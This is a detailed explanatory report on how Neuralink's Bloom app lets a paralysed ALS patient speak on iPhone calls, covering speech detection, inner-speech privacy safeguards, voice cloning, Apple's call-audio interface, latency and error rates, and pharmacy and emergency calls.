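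Most false starts would fall outside calls. In a 20-minute call where Shock is silent for half the time, the rate above predicts 0.1 false starts, or one every ten calls. The real rate during calls is probably higher, because listening to his wife takes more mental activity than watching the garden. He follows her words, prepares an answer and sometimes changes it before speaking. The detector has to avoid triggering during all of this and still trigger as soon as he decides to speak.

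Some false starts would produce no words, because the decoder can output nothing. A cough might produce no words, or the language model might turn the noise into a short, plausible phrase. A reply that the user thinks but doesn't mean to say is more awkward, because the decoder might decode it correctly.

### Inner speech and privacy

Until recently, it was uncertain how much of an unspoken reply a decoder could pick up. iXBT says the implant ignores spontaneous thoughts and memories. This is broadly true in practice, but the most careful study of the question, by Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford University, found that decoders do not always ignore them.

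*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, which Kunz and colleagues published in the journal Cell in 2025, covers four people with electrodes in the motor cortex and severe paralysis from ALS or a stroke. The researchers compared the signals for attempted and imagined words, then tried to decode imagined sentences in real time. Across participants, the word error rate was 14% to 33% with a 50-word vocabulary and 26% to 54% with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

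The best large-vocabulary result, 26%, is close to the 2023 result from Stanford's decoder for attempted speech. The worst would make conversation almost impossible. Inner speech is thus a realistic prospect for people who find attempting to speak exhausting, but for now it would give them many more errors.

In these tests, the researchers asked participants to imagine sentences. To find out whether a decoder could also pick up unprompted words, the team gave them tasks that people tend to do by talking to themselves. In one they counted coloured shapes on a screen, and in another they memorised a short sequence. The decoder recovered some of the number words and some of the sequence at better than chance. These fragments came from tasks chosen to provoke verbal thinking, and they are far from a transcript of someone's private thoughts. They are still worrying for phone calls, because silently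 rehearsing a reply is also verbal thinking and uses the vocabulary the decoder has learned to recognise.

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first is for people who use attempted speech. The researchers added recordings of inner speech to the training data and labelled them as silence, so the decoder learned to output nothing for them. This stopped it from decoding imagined words and largely preserved its performance on attempted ones. The method can work because attempted and imagined speech produce similar signals that still differ along what the team calls a motor-intent dimension, a component of the neural activity that reflects whether the person is trying to move.

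This safeguard suits Shock well because he doesn't have to do anything extra while he talks, and a detector could use the same difference between attempted and imagined speech to stay inactive while he thinks. But the safeguard depends on that difference being clear, and the live signal display encouraged him to experiment with ways of "saying" words in his mind. If he settled on a very slight, effortless attempt, he might save energy but reduce that difference.

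The second safeguard is a password, for people whose decoder works from inner speech and so can't be set to ignore it. The system stays locked until the user imagines a particular phrase. The researchers chose "chitty chitty bang bang", which hardly anyone thinks by accident, and the system recognised it more than 98% of the time.

A password protects Shock's inner speech far better during the 900 silent minutes than during a conversation. Once he had unlocked the decoder to call his wife, it would keep decoding everything he said inwardly until something locked it again. He could imagine the phrase before each remark, but that would only replace the button with another step that takes about as long. It may be sensible to use a password or some other deliberate step to open the call, and a detector trained on motor intent to handle each remark.

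Willett (2025), a co-author of the study, told the German Ethics Council that inner speech may allow faster and more comfortable communication. The slides for that hearing call for care to ensure the user's agency and describe this as "a solvable engineering problem". The two safeguards support that view well, but they come from research sessions. A safeguard that works for an afternoon of prompted tasks may perform differently over months of everyday use, with arguments, daydreams and background television.

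Automatic detection raises another privacy question because the software has to process the implant's signals all day, even when the user has nothing to say. With a button, it can ignore them until he presses it. If the app discards the signals within a second or so, little changes. If it stores them or sends them to a server, the company holds a recording of his brain activity at rest, from which later software might recover more than today's can. iXBT cites an Australian Human Rights Commission finding that 24 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies could sell their users' data. The survey did not include Neuralink, and a clinical trial has stricter rules than a consumer gadget, so the finding is a reason to ask about Shock's data but not evidence of how it is handled.

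### "Hey Neuralink"

In the Grok prototype, the imagined phrase "Hey Neuralink" starts an AI agent instead of speech. In the demonstration, the agent opened YouTube. 凤凰网 explains that someone who moves a cursor with an implant may need dozens of small actions to finish a job and has to watch every one, whereas an agent needs only one sentence. That helps a person whose every word takes effort. Гоменюк reports that the test succeeded, and Neuralink called it an early exploration. Opening a website is about the easiest task to test, and there are no figures for how often the phrase failed or triggered the agent by mistake.

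A false trigger does more harm here because the software then acts on it. If the decoder speaks a stray sentence during a phone call, Shock can say that he didn't mean it. An agent with access to his email could send a message, cancel an appointment or delete a file before he notices, and he would have to stop it through the same decoder that had just made the mistake. A correct trigger followed by a wrong word could be as bad, since "email Dan" and "email Dad" differ by one sound. For anything hard to undo, the agent should show Shock what it is about to do and wait for his approval. This would restore the confirmation step from the September video, but only for the few commands that need it.

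## Sending the generated voice into an iPhone call

The decoder gives Bloom only text, which has to become sound for a phone call. According to Antipov, the software converts the finished text to speech and sends it into the call's audio channel. The voice comes from ordinary text-to-speech technology, which is much older than speech implants. The main difficulties are making it sound like Shock and bypassing the phone's microphone.

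### Rebuilding a voice from recordings

Text-to-speech software typically works in three stages. It first works out how to pronounce the text, so that "Dr" becomes "doctor" and "6:30" becomes "six thirty". A neural network then predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound should have at each frequency in each hundredth of a second. Finally, a program called a vocoder turns the chart into a sound wave. "Bring my coat" takes about 0.8 seconds to say at a normal pace, so at 24,000 samples a second, a common rate for such software, its wave is a list of about 19,200 numbers.

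To imitate a particular person, engineers start with a network already trained on English speech from thousands of people. Another program reduces the person's recordings to a few hundred numbers that describe the voice, including its pitch, breathiness and accent. The network uses these numbers and the text to produce the sentence in something close to that voice. A few minutes of clean speech can be enough. If more recordings are available, engineers can retrain the network on them, which usually copies the person's rhythm and pronunciation better.

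Basenor dates Shock's recordings to before his diagnosis, but the onset of symptoms matters more. If his voice began to change during the pandemic and he was diagnosed in 2024, recordings from 2023 might already contain slurred consonants, which the software would copy. Recordings from 2019 or earlier would be best.

Voice cloning does not depend on speech decoding. Another man with a Neuralink implant moves a cursor by thinking about moving his tongue and jaw, and uses it to type on a laptop. The computer reads his text aloud in a voice cloned from old recordings, according to Digger Insights' *Neuralink Just Gave a Man His Voice Back*, a newsletter article. People who type with their eyes can have the same kind of voice without an operation. Hearing Shock's old voice in a call is moving, but it is not evidence of how well the implant works, because a badly decoded sentence would come out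 in the same voice.

The method loses his tone. The decoded text for "fine" is the same whether he means it cheerfully or sourly, so the software can only estimate his tone from the wording and punctuation. This is a loss for a couple who like to tease each other.

A decoder that produced sound directly from brain activity could keep some of the speaker's tone. Noqta's *Neuralink's VOICE Trial Restores Speech for ALS Patient Using Brain Implant* (2026) reported that Neuralink's engineers want to build one. A team at UC Davis has already tried this method, and its participant changed his intonation and sang simple melodies, according to the trade publication Neurotech Reports. Sergey Stavisky, the study's senior author, told the publication that decoding into text was like text messaging, while the new method was more like a voice call. But listeners understood only about 60% of the words.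 For a call to a pharmacy, a flat voice with the right words is better, so decoding into text first will probably remain the safer choice until directly produced speech becomes much clearer.

### People without good recordings

Many people have more usable recordings of their speech than they think, such as voicemails on relatives' phones and wedding videos, and software can now remove much of the background noise. In 2025 the British company Smartbox recreated the voice of Sarah Ezekiel, an artist who had lost her speech to ALS about 25 years earlier, from eight seconds of sound on an old home video. With so short a clip, the software has to fill in most of the voice from other speakers, so only the family can really judge the likeness.

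Apple's Personal Voice makes a synthetic copy of the user's voice on the iPhone itself. Users have to read phrases aloud to create it, so it is better to record early, while they can still talk. Someone who has already lost speech can't use old voicemails instead. The feature originally required 150 phrases, or about 15 minutes of reading. In 2025 Apple cut this to 10 phrases, which greatly helps people who tire quickly.

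If the only recordings are slurred, engineers can combine them with healthy voices of a similar age and accent. They can also use a brother or sister's voice, and some people pick one they like from a catalogue. Someone who has never been able to speak has no earlier voice to restore.

### Who supplies Neuralink's voice

The only named candidate for the voice software is ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning and text-to-speech. Smith's *Neuralink & ElevenLabs Demo AI Voice Restoration for Brain Implant User* describes a joint demonstration with a Neuralink patient who had lost the ability to speak. The article is weak evidence because it carries an "AI-Generated" label and rests on one short social media post from an account that follows AI news. It does not name the patient, and much of its technical description is guesswork. It suggests that the decoder passes sounds or other speech features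 to the voice software, while Antipov describes finished text.

ElevenLabs is still a plausible supplier, because Smartbox used its software for Ezekiel and Neuralink would have little reason to build a voice generator when it could buy a good one. But no account of the home visit names a supplier, and a demonstration from before the visit, even if genuine, would not show which software Bloom used in October.

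Neuralink wanted to fit the whole decoding system into a phone, but the voice could still come from a server. If so, Bloom would have to send every sentence to another company before Shock's wife could hear it. He would need a data connection as well as a phone signal, and the supplier could change its prices or withdraw the voice. Generating the voice on the phone would avoid these problems, though it might sound slightly less natural.

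### Three routes into the call

The simplest way to get a synthetic voice into a call is to play it from a loudspeaker near the phone. The loudspeaker has to be on a second device because, during a call, an iPhone removes the sound of its own loudspeaker from the microphone signal so that callers don't hear an echo of themselves. This would also remove most of a synthetic voice played by that iPhone. The method works with any phone, but the microphone also picks up other sounds in the room, and noise reduction may remove part of the voice.

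Apple's Live Speech, released in 2023, can send speech into a call without a loudspeaker. The user types a phrase during a phone or FaceTime call, and the iPhone speaks it to the other person in a standard voice or the user's Personal Voice. The user can also save phrases for quick use. Live Speech is enough for many people with ALS who can still type or who select letters with a switch. Shock would need a way to enter the text of each phrase and then tell the iPhone to speak it.

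Bloom, as Küstür reports, puts its audio straight into the microphone stream, the outgoing sound of the call.

| Route | Path of the voice | What the user does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker | Through the air to the phone's microphone | Plays speech on a second device | Room noise and uneven volume |
| Live Speech | From typed text into the call | Enters and sends each phrase | Slow for people who cannot type easily |
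| Microphone stream | From an app into the outgoing audio | Grants permission, then speaks through the app | Depends on the app and Apple's software |

Shock might be able to combine the last two by dictating into Live Speech with Bloom's keyboard. He would still have to send each phrase, so the direct route suits conversation better. The combination could be a useful backup if the calling function failed, though none of the accounts mentions anyone trying it.

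### Apple's documented method

Apple does not let an ordinary app slip sound into a phone call unnoticed. Since iOS 18.2, however, it has offered a method for augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the general term for tools that supplement or replace speech. Apple's *Adding synthesized speech to calls*, a guide for developers, explains it with a small app that has a text field and an on-off button. It works like this:

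1. The user opens the iPhone's accessibility settings and turns on "Add Audio in Calls", which applies to the whole device.
2. The app asks for permission of its own. The iPhone shows a dialog with the developer's reason, and the user accepts or refuses.
3. The app asks the phone's audio system to add spoken audio to calls.
4. During a call, the iPhone plays the app's speech aloud and adds it to the microphone's input.

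The permission is called microphone injection in the programming interface. If the user refuses it, the app stays blocked until the user changes the setting. Requiring permission protects people from apps that might insert advertisements or false statements into their calls. It also means someone with little use of their hands will probably need help with the setup, but only once.

The method works with Phone, FaceTime and most internet calling apps, so the other person on Shock's call would not need to install anything. His wife, for example, could answer on a landline.

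Bloom probably uses this method, though no source says so. 凤凰网 and Küstür both describe the voice going into the microphone stream of an iPhone call, which closely matches how this method works. A documented interface with sample code would also explain how the engineers finished the function in a morning. They could have used something else, such as an accessory that acts as a headset microphone, but that would be an odd choice for an app meant to make life simpler.

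Apple's interface adds generated speech to the microphone's sound rather than replacing it, although 凤凰网 describes Bloom's generated voice as a pure audio stream. If Bloom does use this interface, Shock's wife would also hear the television, or a carer talking to him. He could not mute these noises without also muting the synthetic voice, because muting "will silence all audio".

He could still mute the call while thinking about an answer, so that the listener would not hear the detector's false starts. But he would then have to unmute before replying, so he would again be pressing a button at every turn.

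The app also receives a signal from the iPhone when a call begins and ends. Bloom could use this signal to make its speech detector stricter during calls, or to offer the opening message only when someone can hear it. Because the phone plays the speech locally, Shock hears what his wife hears, so he can notice a wrong word immediately, but not before she has heard it.

Apple's interface carries the generated voice but does not place the call. A caller also has to find a contact, press the call button, perhaps choose a number from a menu, and hang up. Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) credits the company with letting disabled people make phone calls by thought, which could easily suggest that the implant handles these steps too, but the accounts do not explain how Shock did them. If his wife had to dial for him whenever he wanted to ring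 his brother, he could speak on the phone but would have little independence in making calls.

### From the iPhone to the listener's ear

After Bloom's speech joins the microphone stream, the phone compresses it and sends it in small packets, usually 50 a second, as it would any other voice. The receiving phone puts the packets back in order and covers brief gaps by stretching the neighbouring sound. If several packets in a row go missing, a word disappears, even if the decoder recognised it correctly.

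The phone network also limits sound quality. Traditional phone lines carry frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, while many mobile calls now reach 7,000. The difference between "s" and "f" lies largely in the higher frequencies, so "six" and "fix" sound much alike on a traditional line. The cloned voice also loses some of the detail that makes it recognisable as Shock's.

Direct insertion therefore puts clean audio into the call but cannot guarantee good sound at the other end. The engineers could test this by playing the same generated sentences over a mobile call, a landline and FaceTime and asking listeners to write down what they heard. This would separate faults in the audio from faults in the decoder. Neuralink has published no such test.

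### The keyboard, the lock screen and Apple's BCI support

According to 凤凰网, people with ALS can hardly use the standard on-screen keyboard or Siri's dictation. Besides making calls, Shock can use Bloom's keyboard to write a note, answer a message or post on social media without copying text between apps. He can also read a message before he sends it, so mistakes are easier to correct than on a live call.

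The claim that it works in any app is slightly too broad. Apple replaces outside keyboards with its own in password fields and on number pads for phone numbers, and an app's developer can block them entirely. If Bloom uses the normal keyboard system, Shock could write to his bank but might need another method to log in. The rule makes sense for security, but it is hard on people who have only one way to type.

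According to 凤凰网, the lock-screen control uses a Live Activity, a panel that stays on an iPhone's locked screen and shows updates, such as a taxi's progress. On newer iPhones, the panel can also appear in the Dynamic Island, the small area around the front camera.

Speaking from the locked screen may matter more often than phone calls to a man who cannot easily pick up his phone, type a passcode and open an app. If a visitor is about to leave, the man has perhaps three seconds to say "wait". The status display also lets him see that the implant has disconnected before he tries to talk. But Apple has normally ended a Live Activity after eight hours. Unless Neuralink has found a way to renew it, the panel would then stop updating, and somebody might have to open Bloom again.

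Apple's own support for brain implants, announced in May 2025, instead lets a BCI work with Switch Control, an accessibility feature that moves through the items on the screen and lets the user select one with a single signal. Synchron, a competitor of Neuralink whose implant sits in a blood vessel, was the first company to adopt Apple's support. A Synchron user can open an app or press a button this way, but spelling out a sentence is slow because each letter takes at least one selection.

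Bloom supplies whole sentences but, as far as the accounts show, doesn't operate the call controls. Switch Control would complement it well, because it could select the contact and end the call while Bloom supplied the speech. None of the reports links Bloom to Apple's BCI support.

### When part of the chain fails

A call through Bloom depends on at least five things working together: the wireless link from the implant, the decoder, the voice software, the iPhone's call audio and the phone network. Suppose each works for 99% of calls and they fail independently. The chance that all five work is then

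0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.95

or about one failed call in 20. (The 99% is invented. Neuralink has published an error rate for the decoder, but no figures for how reliably any of the five works during calls.)

Losing the implant connection during a call is probably the worst of the likely failures, because the phone line stays open. Shock's wife would hear the room but no answer. She could not tell whether he was thinking, the software had crashed or he was ill, and he would have no voice to explain. The app could detect the lost signal and play a stored sentence such as "My device has disconnected, please stay on the line". This safeguard would be simple to add because it needs neither the implant nor the decoder. The lock-screen panel warns Shock about the connection but doesn't alert the person he is calling.

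If the implant's battery runs out, the phone still works and can play stored phrases, but if the phone's battery runs out, Shock loses the call, the keyboard and the voice at once. Automatic speech detection probably drains both batteries faster, because the implant has to transmit and the app has to process signals all day. Before relying on Bloom to call for help, Shock would need a charged backup that does not use the same phone.

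An operating system update can cause trouble even if it changes nothing in Bloom. iPhones often install updates overnight and restart, after which most apps don't work normally until the owner enters the passcode, and Face ID can't replace it. Shock could wake up unable to speak through the phone until somebody unlocked it. An update might also change how the phone handles wireless connections, keyboards or call audio. Using Apple's documented interface reduces this risk, because Apple has a reason to keep it working for other AAC apps. Neuralink could reduce it further by turning off automatic updates on participants' phones and testing each new version first, but this would delay security fixes.

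### The listener who thinks it is a scam

Even when the whole chain works perfectly, a call can fail because the listener hangs up. People have learned to distrust calls that open with silence followed by a smooth synthetic voice. Shock's calls may well begin this way, because he has to attempt his first words before the software can say them. A receptionist who waits two seconds for a reply might mistake his call for an automated sales call.

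A lifelike voice doesn't necessarily help. Criminals clone people's voices to ask their relatives for money, so an old friend who knows that Shock can no longer talk has good reason to be suspicious of a call in his healthy voice. A plainly artificial voice might worry the friend less. Strangers, however, have less reason to hang up on a natural voice.

In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law that restricts robocalls. Later that year it recognised that rules against synthetic callers can also restrict people who have no other voice, and proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such technology to talk on the phone.

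Neuralink's app can play an optional message at the start of a call. Küstür calls it a small but functional detail that helps people who have never heard of such a system make sense of the conversation. The accounts do not give its exact wording. A 16-word message such as "Hello, this is Ken. I'm using a speech device, so my replies may take a moment" would take about six seconds at conversational speed. Because the app can store the message, it can play it as soon as the other person answers, without an opening silence while speech is decoded.

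The message can't prove who is calling. A fraudster could play the same message, which would also give them an excuse for strange pauses. A cautious listener should still call back on a known number or ask about something only Shock would know. Banks that identify customers by voice need another method for him, because if his voice clone can pass the check, anyone else with a copy of it could too.

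Disclosure also takes away some of his privacy. His wife knows about the implant, and his doctor presumably does too, but a landlord or potential employer doesn't need to. People with ordinary voices rarely have to mention their health when they call about a flat. If he says that he uses a speech device, the listener may guess that he is seriously ill, speak to him as if he could not understand, or ask to talk to a carer instead.

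This is a good reason to keep the message optional and its wording modest. "I'm using a speech device" explains the voice and the pauses without mentioning ALS or a brain implant. Shock could leave the message off for family, turn it on for unfamiliar numbers and change the setting for a particular call. He would not deceive anyone by leaving it off, as long as the words are his own. If an AI agent made the call and chose what to say, the listener would have a much stronger claim to know.

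## Keeping a phone conversation going

Across a table, Shock's wife can see that he is trying to answer her. On the phone she hears only silence, which could mean that he is composing a reply, didn't hear the question, has taken offence or has lost the connection. Phone engineers dealt with a mild version of this problem long ago. Digital phones send very little data while a caller is silent, and people who heard nothing thought the line had gone dead, so the phone at the other end plays a faint artificial hiss called comfort noise.

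### How long people normally wait for an answer

In 2009 Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed the answers to yes-or-no questions in recordings of informal conversation in ten languages. The average gap was about 0.2 seconds, ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to just under half a second in Danish, with English near the middle. Even naming a familiar object in a picture takes about 0.6 seconds without preparation, so people can answer this quickly only because they start planning a reply while the other person is still talking.

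Small delays change how listeners judge a speaker. Felicia Roberts and colleagues (2006) had people listen to phone conversations in which someone agreed to a request immediately, after 0.6 seconds or after 1.2 seconds. The longer the pause, the less willing the speaker seemed, although the words were the same. A brain implant adds far more than 1.2 seconds, so a stranger who doesn't know the reason for the delay may think the speaker is reluctant or confused every time they answer.

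Shock's words also come slowly. One VOICE participant reached 75 words a minute, about half the 160 of ordinary English conversation. Digger Insights puts reading aloud at 120 to 150 and says the VOICE trial is working towards that range. 凤凰网 considers 75 fast enough for fairly fluent conversation. That pace is reasonable, since people often talk with slow speakers, but the wait before the first word is a bigger difficulty on the phone.

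### The delay for a 12-word sentence

Suppose Shock wants to say "Could you pick up some milk on your way home from work". At 75 words a minute, attempting and decoding the 12 words takes

12 ÷ 75 × 60 = 9.6 seconds

If Bloom waits for the full sentence before it speaks, his wife hears nothing during this time. The software then needs perhaps a second of silence to detect that he has finished, and another half-second to generate the audio. (Both figures are assumptions, because Neuralink has published neither.) She hears the first word 11.1 seconds after he started. Playing the sentence at a normal pace takes another 4.5 seconds, as long as a person with an ordinary voice would take to say it, so she hears "work" at 15.6 seconds.

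TweakTown reported that Neuralink's process took a few seconds in March. That fits this estimate if the sentences in the demonstration were short. A one-word answer takes only 0.8 seconds to decode, so most of its delay comes from the waiting and the voice software.

| Words in the remark | Time to attempt it | First sound, if the app waits for the end | Chance that every word is right |
|---|---|---|---|
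| 1 | 0.8 s | 2.3 s | 94% |
| 3 | 2.4 s | 3.9 s | 84% |
| 6 | 4.8 s | 6.3 s | 70% |
| 12 | 9.6 s | 11.1 s | 49% |

Even "yes" takes about ten times as long to arrive as the average answer in the study by Stivers and colleagues. This delay can cause misunderstandings as well as awkwardness. If Shock's wife asks "Are you hungry?", hears nothing for two seconds and adds "Or are you in pain?", his "yes" to the first question arrives just after the second. Answering "yes, hungry" would prevent the confusion but take another 0.8 seconds.

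Delays also make people talk over each other. After five seconds of silence, his wife will probably say something, and his sentence may start playing in the middle of hers. Bloom could hold the audio until she pauses, but by then the sentence might no longer fit the conversation. The accounts don't describe what Bloom does when both people talk at once.

### How often the whole sentence is right

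The last column of the table applies the same participant's 5.8% error rate to each word of a 12-word sentence. If errors are independent, all 12 words are right about 49% of the time (0.942 to the twelfth power). In a call with 20 such sentences, about ten would contain a mistake.

Real errors bunch in difficult sentences, which can change the result a good deal. Suppose 80% of sentences are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and the other 20% are hard, with an error rate of 21%. The average is still 5.8%, but the share of perfect 12-word sentences becomes

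0.8 × 0.98¹² + 0.2 × 0.79¹² = 64%

The hard sentences, however, have only a 6% chance of coming out right, and repeating them word for word would probably not help much.

The calculation has other weaknesses. Word error rate counts extra words as errors, so it is not exactly the chance that a given word is wrong. Longer sentences give the language model more context, which may make each word easier to decode. Everyday speech may also be harder to decode than the speech in the test behind the 5.8%. Harrell's decoder was more than 99% accurate in tests but 92% accurate in daily life, according to Губайловский. At 92% accuracy, about 37% of 12-word sentences would be perfect if errors were independent.

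Shock could break his request into pieces, such as "Could you get milk?" followed by "On your way home", so that his wife hears something after about five seconds instead of 11. If the first piece comes out wrong, she can ask about it before he puts effort into the rest. Splitting the request doesn't make the decoder more accurate.

### Waiting for the sentence or speaking immediately

Waiting for the full sentence gives the software a chance to fix its mistakes. For example, if Shock begins a sentence with "the bill", the decoder might not be able to distinguish "b" from "p", and "the pill" would be just as plausible. If the next words are "came from the bank", the language model can go back and choose "bill". Once the system has said "pill" aloud, it's too late for the model to change the word, or for Shock to correct it if he notices the mistake on his screen.

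The alternative is streaming, in which the computer produces sound while the person is still trying to speak. It can read out each word as soon as the decoder identifies it, or it can skip text and turn brain activity directly into sound. Two studies from 2025 show what the direct method could do by then.

Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and UC San Francisco published *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication* in Nature Neuroscience. Their only participant was the woman paralysed by a stroke who had used the San Francisco system of 2023. She silently tried to say sentences shown on a screen while 253 electrodes recorded activity from the surface of her brain. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converted the latest activity into small units of speech sound, and a synthesiser played them in a voice modelled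 on her own before the stroke. The first sound came about a second after the system detected her attempt to speak. Her earlier system had needed about eight seconds to produce a sentence.

She reached about 91 words a minute with a set of 50 stock phrases and about 48 with sentences from a 1,024-word vocabulary. The sentences were also much less intelligible, with more than half the words wrong, compared with roughly one in eight for the stock phrases. For a phone call, the system was fast enough to be useful but reliable only for phrases that a person could have stored in advance.

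The other study, *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, published in Nature by Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues, describes the UC Davis system that let a participant, Harrell, sing simple melodies. Every hundredth of a second, a network estimated features of the intended sound, including its pitch, and a vocoder turned them into audio. Harrell could no longer speak clearly, so the researchers had no good recordings to train the network on. Instead, they generated synthetic speech from each training sentence and lined up its syllables with his brain activity.

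The delay was one-fortieth of a second, according to Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025), about as long as people take to hear their own voice. This is not directly comparable with Littlejohn's one second, which includes the time from detecting the attempt to producing the first audible sound, but either would be a big improvement on 11 seconds.

Harrell could make interjections and say words the system had never encountered, so a streaming voice would be better than a text decoder for a family nickname or a made-up word. Listeners understood 60% of Harrell's words with the system and 4% without it. At 60%, if they caught each word independently, they would understand a whole 12-word sentence only about once in 460 attempts. In practice, listeners would often guess the gist. When asked to pick the sentence they had heard from six options, they were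 right about 94% of the time.

That last result suggests that how well people understand a streaming voice depends a lot on who is listening. Shock's wife might need only a few clear words to recognise a familiar complaint about the neighbours. A stranger taking down an address has no short list to choose from. The phone network would also remove some of the sound that the laboratory listeners could hear.

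No successor from 2026 appears to have solved this. The UC Davis team's study of long-term independent use, published in the June issue of Nature Medicine and cited in NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*, used a decoder that produces text. The study began before the streaming work was finished, so its choice of method is weak evidence of which one the team would now prefer. Neuralink also wants to skip the text, but if Antipov is right, Bloom was still reading out decoded text in the October call.

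A mixture of the two methods might work best on the phone. The streaming voice could supply short responses such as "mm-hm" and "oh no", which show that the user is listening and need tone and timing more than clear consonants. Text could be used for full sentences. The software would have to recognise which kind of remark the user was attempting, though, and if it misclassified a sentence as a short response, the other person would hear part of it as a mumble.

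### Correcting a word before or after it is heard

Neuralink's keyboard has a correction tool for decoding errors. 凤凰网 reports that Shock uses his implant to pick one of the suggested replacements, so he doesn't have to delete the wrong word and attempt it again.

The software can't check its output against what Shock meant, so it can't detect every mistake. It probably offers alternatives when the decoder gives two words similar scores, such as "coat" and "goat". This would miss a wrong word that scored well above the others. 凤凰网 doesn't explain how the tool chooses the words, or whether Shock can ask for alternatives when it offers none.

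Good suggestions could correct most of the errors. If Shock noticed every wrong word and the right one appeared among the suggestions 80% of the time, the effective error rate would fall from 5.8% to about 1.2%, and 87% of 12-word sentences would have no errors. The 80% is an invented figure, and a generous one, because a list of replacements can't restore a word that the decoder left out.

Correcting a sentence during a call leaves the listener waiting in silence. Reading the sentence might take two seconds and choosing a replacement three, which would delay the first spoken word from 11 seconds to 16. None of the accounts says that the correction tool works during calls. The News International describes the participant confirming his phrase in the September demonstration. If that meant approving the words before the computer spoke them, the correction tool could fit into a similar step.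 Ideally, Shock could turn that step on for a call to his bank and off for a call to his wife.

Otherwise he has to repair the conversation after the listener has heard the mistake, as everyone does. Four methods seem practical:

- Holding phrases: the app plays a stored remark such as "Still here, just answering" if Shock has been attempting a sentence for more than about three seconds. A soft tone every few seconds would interrupt less and could serve the same purpose.
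- Repeating: the app replays the last sentence exactly. This helps if the phone line swallowed a word, but it only repeats the error if the decoder chose the wrong one.
- Rephrasing: Shock replaces the troublesome word with one that sounds different, such as "jacket" for "coat". This gives the decoder a new signal to work with.
- Spelling: Shock attempts a code word for each letter, such as "Bravo" for B, because the names of letters like B, D and P are hard to tell apart both for the decoder and over the phone.

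Metzger and colleagues tested a version of the last method in 2022. They had a man with severe paralysis spell sentences by silently trying to say code words for the letters. He reached 29.4 characters a minute, and about 6% of the characters were wrong. At that speed, spelling the 12 letters of "atorvastatin", a common cholesterol drug, would take about 25 seconds. That is tolerable for one important word in a call but too slow for a conversation. A language model with a list of 1,152 ordinary words also reduced his errors, but it would not help with drug names.

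The listener can help too, by asking yes-or-no questions. Shock can answer "Did you say Tuesday?" with one word, whereas "Sorry, what?" makes him start again. People who talk regularly with users of communication devices learn this, but a call-centre worker may never have spoken to one. The opening message could ask for yes-or-no questions, although a longer message gives the listener more time to hang up.

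### Joking with a spouse

Mistakes matter least in the kind of call Shock made, where neither he nor his wife has to act on what the other says. If the decoder gets a word wrong in a joke, the mistake may make it funnier, and she can ask what he meant.

Delay does more damage to jokes and teasing. A joke that comes 11 seconds after the remark it answers is usually too late, and a couple who tease each other depend on quick replies. Short replies can still work. "You wish" takes 1.6 seconds to attempt and would reach her after about 3.1 seconds, which is late but usable if she waits for it. She seems to have done so, judging from accounts of their call.

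For this call, Bloom should speak as soon as it can and skip any confirmation. Streaming would suit this call better than the other two, because Shock's wife of many years can fill in a lot of missing words. The voice could also make a remark sound dry or affectionate. A few stored sounds would help too, since his side of the call has no laugh unless somebody records or generates one.

The backup can be simple. If the decoder works poorly one evening, he can text her with the keyboard, by eye-tracking or with help from a carer, or they can talk when she gets home. Losing a pleasant call matters to them, but it puts nobody in danger.

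### Ordering from a pharmacy

A pharmacy order reverses these priorities. A pharmacist can wait ten seconds, at least after an explanation, but a wrong drug or dose could hurt someone. Take the order "I need a refill of riluzole, fifty milligrams, for Kenneth Shock, please". (Riluzole is a standard ALS drug, used here only as an example.) Four of the order's 12 words have to be right: the drug, the dose and both names. With a word error rate of 5.8%, all four would be right about 79% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because language models handle drug names and surnames badly. "Fifty" could also become "fifteen", which would sound plausible.

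The pharmacist would catch many of these errors, since a refill has to match a prescription on file. A mistake is more dangerous when Shock asks for advice, because there is no record to check it against. If "I took two" becomes "I took ten", the pharmacist may send him to hospital, and the opposite error could keep him from going when he needs to.

The best protection is to decode as little as possible during the call. Shock could write the order beforehand with the keyboard, correct it without anyone waiting, and have Bloom play it when the pharmacist answers. He would include his date of birth and the prescription number, which pharmacies usually ask for. He would then need live decoding only for unexpected questions, and he could ask the pharmacist to read the order back before hanging up.

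Automated menus are harder for Bloom to use than talking to a pharmacist, because many accept a spoken answer for only a few seconds before repeating the question or ending the call. His delay could exceed that limit even for a short answer, and he would need another way to control the phone to press a number on the keypad. For a routine refill, the pharmacy's website or app would usually be better than a call and should be the first backup.

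An AI agent could also make the call. In December 2026 EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* reported that Grok can phone businesses and individuals for verified users in the United States. The user approves each call, follows a live transcript, and can join in or hang up. Grok must identify itself as a virtual assistant. It could answer a pharmacist without Bloom's delay. The implant would need to decode only Shock's instruction to Grok, which he could check before approving the call.

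The arrangement works less well for someone who speaks slowly. If Grok tells a pharmacist the wrong dose, an ordinary user can interrupt at once, but Shock might need five seconds or more to say what is wrong. Hanging up would be quicker if he has a reliable way to press the button. A pharmacist may also refuse to discuss a patient's medicines with a machine. EconoTimes doesn't connect the feature to Neuralink's Grok prototype, and the accounts of the home visit don't suggest that Shock has used the feature to make a call.

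### Calling for help in an emergency

In an emergency call, both delay and errors can be dangerous. American 911 operators normally begin by asking where the emergency is. If Shock answered with a 12-word sentence, the operator would first hear about 11 seconds of silence and might think the call was accidental. Operators often ring back after a silent call, but that takes more time, and Shock would have to answer. An error in the house number could send the ambulance to the wrong address even though the call sounded successful.

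Stored speech is better for the first message. Bloom could play the 14 words "I have ALS and cannot speak. Please send an ambulance to 12 Oak Street" in about five seconds, with the correct address every time. If Shock had to attempt them live, the first sound would come after nearly 13 seconds, and the whole message would be right about 43% of the time. The app should repeat the message until the operator responds, because people miss details when a call begins unexpectedly.

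After that, the operator will have questions that nobody can store answers to. Yes-or-no questions are the safest, especially if Shock can trigger "yes" and "no" without the decoder. Because of the delay, the operator might match an answer to the wrong question, so the stored message should include a request to wait for an answer after each question.

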